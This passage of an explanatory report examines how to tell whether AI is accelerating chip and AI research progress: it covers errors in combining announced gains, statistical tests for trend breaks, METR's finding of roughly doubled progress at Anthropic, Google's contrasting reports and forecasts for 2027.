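| How long is the delay? | None; already in use when announced | At least until the end of 2026 |
| Can the gain recur? | At most about 4% more from this kernel | Yes, for new models, up to the chip's limit |

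If a kernel's share of the running time is unknown, it helps to try a low and a high value. Making the kernel 1.8 times as fast speeds up the whole workload by 2% if its share is 5%, and by 29% if its share is half. When the result varies that much, the announcement doesn't contain enough information for a forecast.

Multiplying best cases is a common error. At best, Jalapeño did 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia system, its best AI-written kernel was 1.8 times as fast, and AMD's best circuit improved by 14%. Multiplying these gains gives 3.9, but no system has all three, and each figure is the top of a range. Medians that include failures, like those of Wu and colleagues, are a much better guide.

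Multiplying can also count one gain twice. The benchmark that gave the 1.9 may already have used AI-written kernels, and any power the smaller circuits save is already included in the chip's work per watt. Repeated announcements create the same risk. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) lists the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures that Google DeepMind had published seven months earlier. Someone who adds up announcements could count each figure again, and could also count the 23% and the 1% separately, though they describe the same improvement.

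The most serious error is to credit AI with a whole project. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) is unusually clear about who did what. People set the goal, built the tests, collected reference code and switched models when progress stalled, while the agents searched for faster kernels. Few companies report this division of work, so forecasters often credit AI with the full result. In the data-centre example, the new chip gave research 41% more power. If AI's design work had raised work per watt by 3%, and people were responsible for the rest, AI's contribution to that increase would be only about 3%.

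## Whether the overall trends have bent

Many of these conversions can't be completed because a company hasn't published some share or cost. The alternative is to look at overall trends. If AI is speeding up chip-making or AI research, hardware or AI ability should eventually improve faster than before, by more than higher spending can explain. This approach captures gains that companies never announced and ignores announced gains that made no difference, but it needs years of data.

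### Testing for a bend

On an ordinary graph, steady percentage growth curves upwards, so it looks as if it is accelerating. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage changes have equal heights, so steady growth forms a straight line. A level gain moves that line up once, and a growth gain makes it steeper.

To test for a break, a researcher chooses a date, fits one straight line to the data before it and another to the data after it, and compares the slopes. The standard error measures how much the estimated difference typically varies by chance. By convention, a difference of at least two standard errors counts as a real change, because chance alone produces one that large only about one time in twenty.

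Before running the test, the researcher should choose a date for the possible bend, such as the year the first chips designed with AI agents went on sale. Anyone who tries every date and reports the largest bend will often find one by chance. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how to correct for such a search, and the correction raises the threshold for significance to roughly three standard errors.

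Capability indices need different handling. The Epoch Capabilities Index is already close to logarithmic, because it rises by a roughly fixed number of points each time effective computation grows by a given factor. Taking its logarithm would make steady progress look like a slowdown.

### How long a bend takes to show

Suppose hardware improvement rises from 35% to 45% a year. In logarithms, the annual gain rises from 0.300 to 0.372, a difference of 0.071. Suppose also that individual years scatter around the line by 0.15 in logarithms, or about 16%, because companies launch products irregularly. Even if the researcher knows the old growth rate exactly, the new one has to come from n annual observations, and its standard error is:

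0.15 × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

| Annual observations since the change | Standard error of the new growth rate | Size of the bend in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.036 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 3.1 |

The change reaches two standard errors after about six observations. At that point the researcher has only a 50% chance of detecting it, because random error is as likely to put the estimate below that threshold as above it. With eight observations, the chance is about 86%.

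The formula lets the new line start at any height, so that a one-time gain in level isn't mistaken for faster growth. A researcher who could rule out such gains would need only four observations. If a disappointing manufacturing process also sets back every later chip, the errors accumulate from year to year, and the same bend takes 18 years to reach two standard errors.

The lack of a visible break in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a recent loop. If the faster rate began in January 2025, hardware would be 15% better by the end of 2026 than on its old path, a gap smaller than the scatter in a typical year. Someone who gave the change a 50% probability, and then saw both years land exactly on the old line, should still give it 36%. The wait is longer for chips designed with the AI tools of 2025, which should be on sale by about 2028. If they improve faster from then on, the sixth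 annual observation will arrive in 2033.

### More spending can bend a trend too

The computation used to train leading models depends on how much developers spend and how much computation each dollar buys. If spending growth rose from 3.5-fold to 4.5-fold a year while chips kept improving at 49% a year, computation would grow nearly sevenfold a year instead of fivefold, and the trend would bend even though chip progress had not sped up. Performance per dollar removes the effect of spending, but it depends on prices, which include the supplier's profit. When memory is scarce and prices rise, performance per dollar can stall even as the technology improves. Performance per watt doesn't depend on price, so it is a good second check.

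Neither measure accounts for research spending, which can also make chips improve faster. The earlier formula, in which the growth rate equals research effort divided by A^β, can correct for this. If chip improvement sped up from 35% to 45% a year, the logarithmic growth rate would rise by 24%. After five years at 35%, chips are 4.5 times as good, and with β at the historical 0.2, sustaining the same growth rate takes 35% more research effort. To reach the new rate without AI, chip companies would therefore need 1.67 times their original research effort (1.24 × 1.35), an increase of about 11% a year over the five years.

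Wong and colleagues describe design effort that grows 25% a year, or threefold in five years. If all hardware research grew that fast, the formula would predict a bend to more than 45% from spending alone. With β at 0.56, the value that recent growth rates suggest, a bend to 45% would require 2.9 times the effort, so higher spending could still explain all of it. A steeper trend is evidence that AI makes hardware research more productive only if it is steeper than the formula predicts from spending, and that prediction is uncertain because β is uncertain.

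### Where the series stand

| Series | Rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training leading language models | Fivefold a year | Since 2020 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 49% a year | Since 2023 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | About 40% a year | Long-run estimate from 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models | 14 points a year | Since September 2024 |
| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | 13-fold fall a year | Estimate from September 2026 |

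All five figures come from Epoch AI. The one for performance per dollar looks most like a bend in hardware, because it is 49% a year and Epoch AI put the long-run rate at only about 30% in 2024. With the scatter assumed above, a rise of that size would reach two standard errors after four annual observations, so the change may be real. But the two estimates may not be comparable. Newer chips get much of their rated speed from arithmetic with fewer digits, and those gains can't continue for long because the numbers are already down to a few bits. AI design agents came too late to have caused much of the change, whereas AI companies' spending on chips rose enormously over the period.

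The cost figure is from Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). A 13-fold fall every year is extremely fast, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it would be evidence of acceleration only if the fall had been slower before. The rate also varies widely between tests. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell in less than 18 months from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents, a rate of over 80-fold a year.

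This series is also a poor way to detect a chip loop. If better chips account for a factor of 1.49 in the 13-fold fall, everything else accounts for a factor of about 8.7. Raising hardware improvement from 49% to 60% a year would turn the 13-fold fall into a 14-fold one, too small a change to distinguish from noise. Price changes can move the series much more without any technical progress. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the cost of running one task from its benchmark on that Google model as $1.99 during a launch promotion and $3.98 at the standard price.

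The capabilities index bent in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A jump by a single company isn't enough to show that it bent again in 2026. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, 23 points above Google's previous model of its class, released more than seven months earlier. But that score only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Google may mostly have been catching up.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers similar explanations for why Anthropic's Mythos model scored above the trend. The result might have been a fluke, Anthropic might previously have been behind, or it might have increased training computation by an unusually large amount. Such an increase brings forward progress that would have come later, so slower growth might follow.

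### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

The strongest evidence of a second bend is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks.

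Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasoning models spread during the earlier period, so they can't easily account for the increase.

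The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that the choice of models also matters. With public models alone, one can argue that Mythos was a level gain, a single step up with the same slope before and after. Mowshowitz finds that this argument fails once the data include models that Anthropic has used internally but not released. Including them also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

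Using the internal models is sensible, since they help Anthropic's researchers. But it could introduce an error if older models are dated by their public release and the newest ones by when they became available internally. If that dated the newest model two months earlier, a year's progress would appear to take ten months, and the measured rate would be 1.2 times the true rate. Dating every model by its first internal use would avoid this.

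METR says that spending on computation doesn't explain the result, and it is confident that training computation didn't start growing faster. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

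The index may also become less reliable as Anthropic's benchmarks approach their maximum scores, because a test with few points left to gain can fail to show further acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find the same difficulty with public models, whose research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

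### What a doubling would require

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence, has worked out how much AI would have to help each researcher to double the pace of progress. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, better software and more training computation each used to add one unit of progress a year. If computation still adds one, software has to add three to double the total from two units to four. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) therefore estimates that software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

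Software research needs both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and combine in the Cobb–Douglas way, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computation takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Several months of fast progress have also used up easy ideas, so Cotra guesses the true figure today is around ten.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits surprisingly well, but such reports are shaky evidence. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about their own productivity.

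The bottleneck objection makes the doubling harder to believe. In the earlier example, where experiments made up half the cost of research, unlimited thinking only doubled the output. That would rule out Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3. The acceleration must therefore be smaller than METR estimates, unless labour replaces experiments more easily than in that example or AI helps researchers get more from each experiment.

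AI can speed up research this much without doing it alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) likewise concludes from early results on a test called InnovationEval that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

Anthropic has made a trend test part of its safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" has two conditions. Abilities must improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation rather than computation must plausibly explain the change. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it has already done so. The test is weakest in attributing the change to AI, because a company can measure a doubling much more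 easily than it can establish the cause.

### Google's two accounts

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", with AI automating some components while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computation and organisational investment. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

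The 88% figure is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose every code change used to take the same amount of an engineer's time. If AI now makes 12% of the changes alone and doesn't help with the rest, the same engineering time yields 1.14 times as many changes (1/0.88). If it also halves the time engineers spend on the rest, the same time yields 2.3 times as many (1/0.44). Google could report 88% in both cases. The steady index is better evidence, but a few models from one company would not reveal a modest bend, for the reasons in the worked example.

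At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) says he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

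Both accounts can be true. AI might do much of the work while research gets harder fast enough to offset its help, which would leave the index on its earlier trend. Faster releases don't show that progress has accelerated, because each one may bring less improvement. The trend may also have changed between October and late November. The October report deserves more weight on whether progress had accelerated by then, because its finding refers to a measured series, while Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion in an interview.

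The trends at Google and Anthropic may differ because the companies' indices contain different tests, or because Anthropic uses AI in research more effectively. It would help if METR or another outside group examined both companies with the same benchmarks and rule for dating models.

### From one laboratory to a forecast for 2027

METR's result changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI makes current progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be at the historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer, because 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measurement is 0.72. Other plausible values for the two inputs give very different results:

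| Total speed-up | AI's contribution if it causes 50% of the extra | AI's contribution if it causes 80% of the extra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

METR said it would not be surprised by a total near 1.3 or 3, and its 80% figure is a guess. So 1.7 is a reasonable central estimate, but the range around it is wide.

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They get mid-2028 by extending the trend in employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold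 in November 2026. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

Nearly all of the evidence concerns one company, so the agreement on roughly 2027 is less impressive than the number of methods suggests. Even the fastest-progress version of their earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They conclude that the model was wrong, and they may be right, but a result the model made so unlikely is also a reason to doubt the measurement. They say their quickly written analysis may contain modelling errors, though they don't expect these to change the main conclusions.

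The new evidence weakens one earlier argument against acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues judged the software loop too weak because each index point seemed to add only about 9% to research productivity. Lifland and colleagues argue that the effect of each point must have grown recently. If so, the estimate may be out of date. But one year at twice the old rate could be the start of lasting acceleration, a permanently higher rate, or a growth spurt that ends at the next bottleneck. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which makes an early end less likely.

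None of this is evidence for a loop through chips, materials or science. METR measured faster progress without faster growth in training computation, which suggests that the speedup came from software. Kavukcuoglu was also talking about AI that helps build AI models. A software loop could still strengthen a later chip loop, because chip designers would get better AI sooner. That effect would not appear in the hardware series for several years.

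### Tests that could give an answer sooner

Tracking design time for each chip generation could reveal a change before the chips go on sale. A company would record the time from a fixed specification to tape-out for successive chips, along with their complexity and the engineers' hours. Designing more complex chips in the same time would also count as a gain. Suppose design times vary by about 20% for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI shortens them by 20%. If seven companies each compared one chip designed before they adopted AI with one designed afterwards, the average difference would be about two standard errors. They could do this within a single generation, without waiting for six years of performance data. The result would show whether design had become faster, but not whether chips were also improving at a faster rate.

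Research effort per unit of hardware improvement is harder to measure but more relevant. Research effort should include spending on AI as well as on people. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on engineers and its chips improve by 40% a year. It then switches to spending $60 million on engineers and $60 million on AI, and the chips still improve by 40%. Improvement per dollar spent on engineers has risen by 67%, but improvement per dollar of total research spending has fallen by 17%.

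Because research gets harder, improvement per unit of effort would normally fall. With β at 0.2 and hardware improving 35% a year, it would fall by about 6% a year. If it stayed level for five years instead, it would end up 35% above the level expected from past trends, so even a flat trend could be a sign of a feedback loop.

Comparing early and late adopters would remove changes that affect every field, such as a recession or cheaper computers. Researchers would calculate how much each field's rate of improvement had changed since AI tools became available, then compare the average change in the two groups. Averaging over many fields also reduces the noise. With the scatter assumed earlier, a bend from 35% to 45% would be only 1.1 standard errors after four annual observations of one field. With ten early fields and ten late ones, it would be 2.4 standard errors in the same time, if the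 noise in each field is independent.

The groups being compared should have followed similar trends before AI arrived. Researchers would still have to adjust for spending, since some of the earliest adopters, such as chip design, have also attracted heavy investment. Late adopters may also benefit from the early ones' advances, for instance by buying better chips, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Comparing companies within one part of the chip industry would reduce both problems, particularly if a supplier of AI tools gave them access in a random order.
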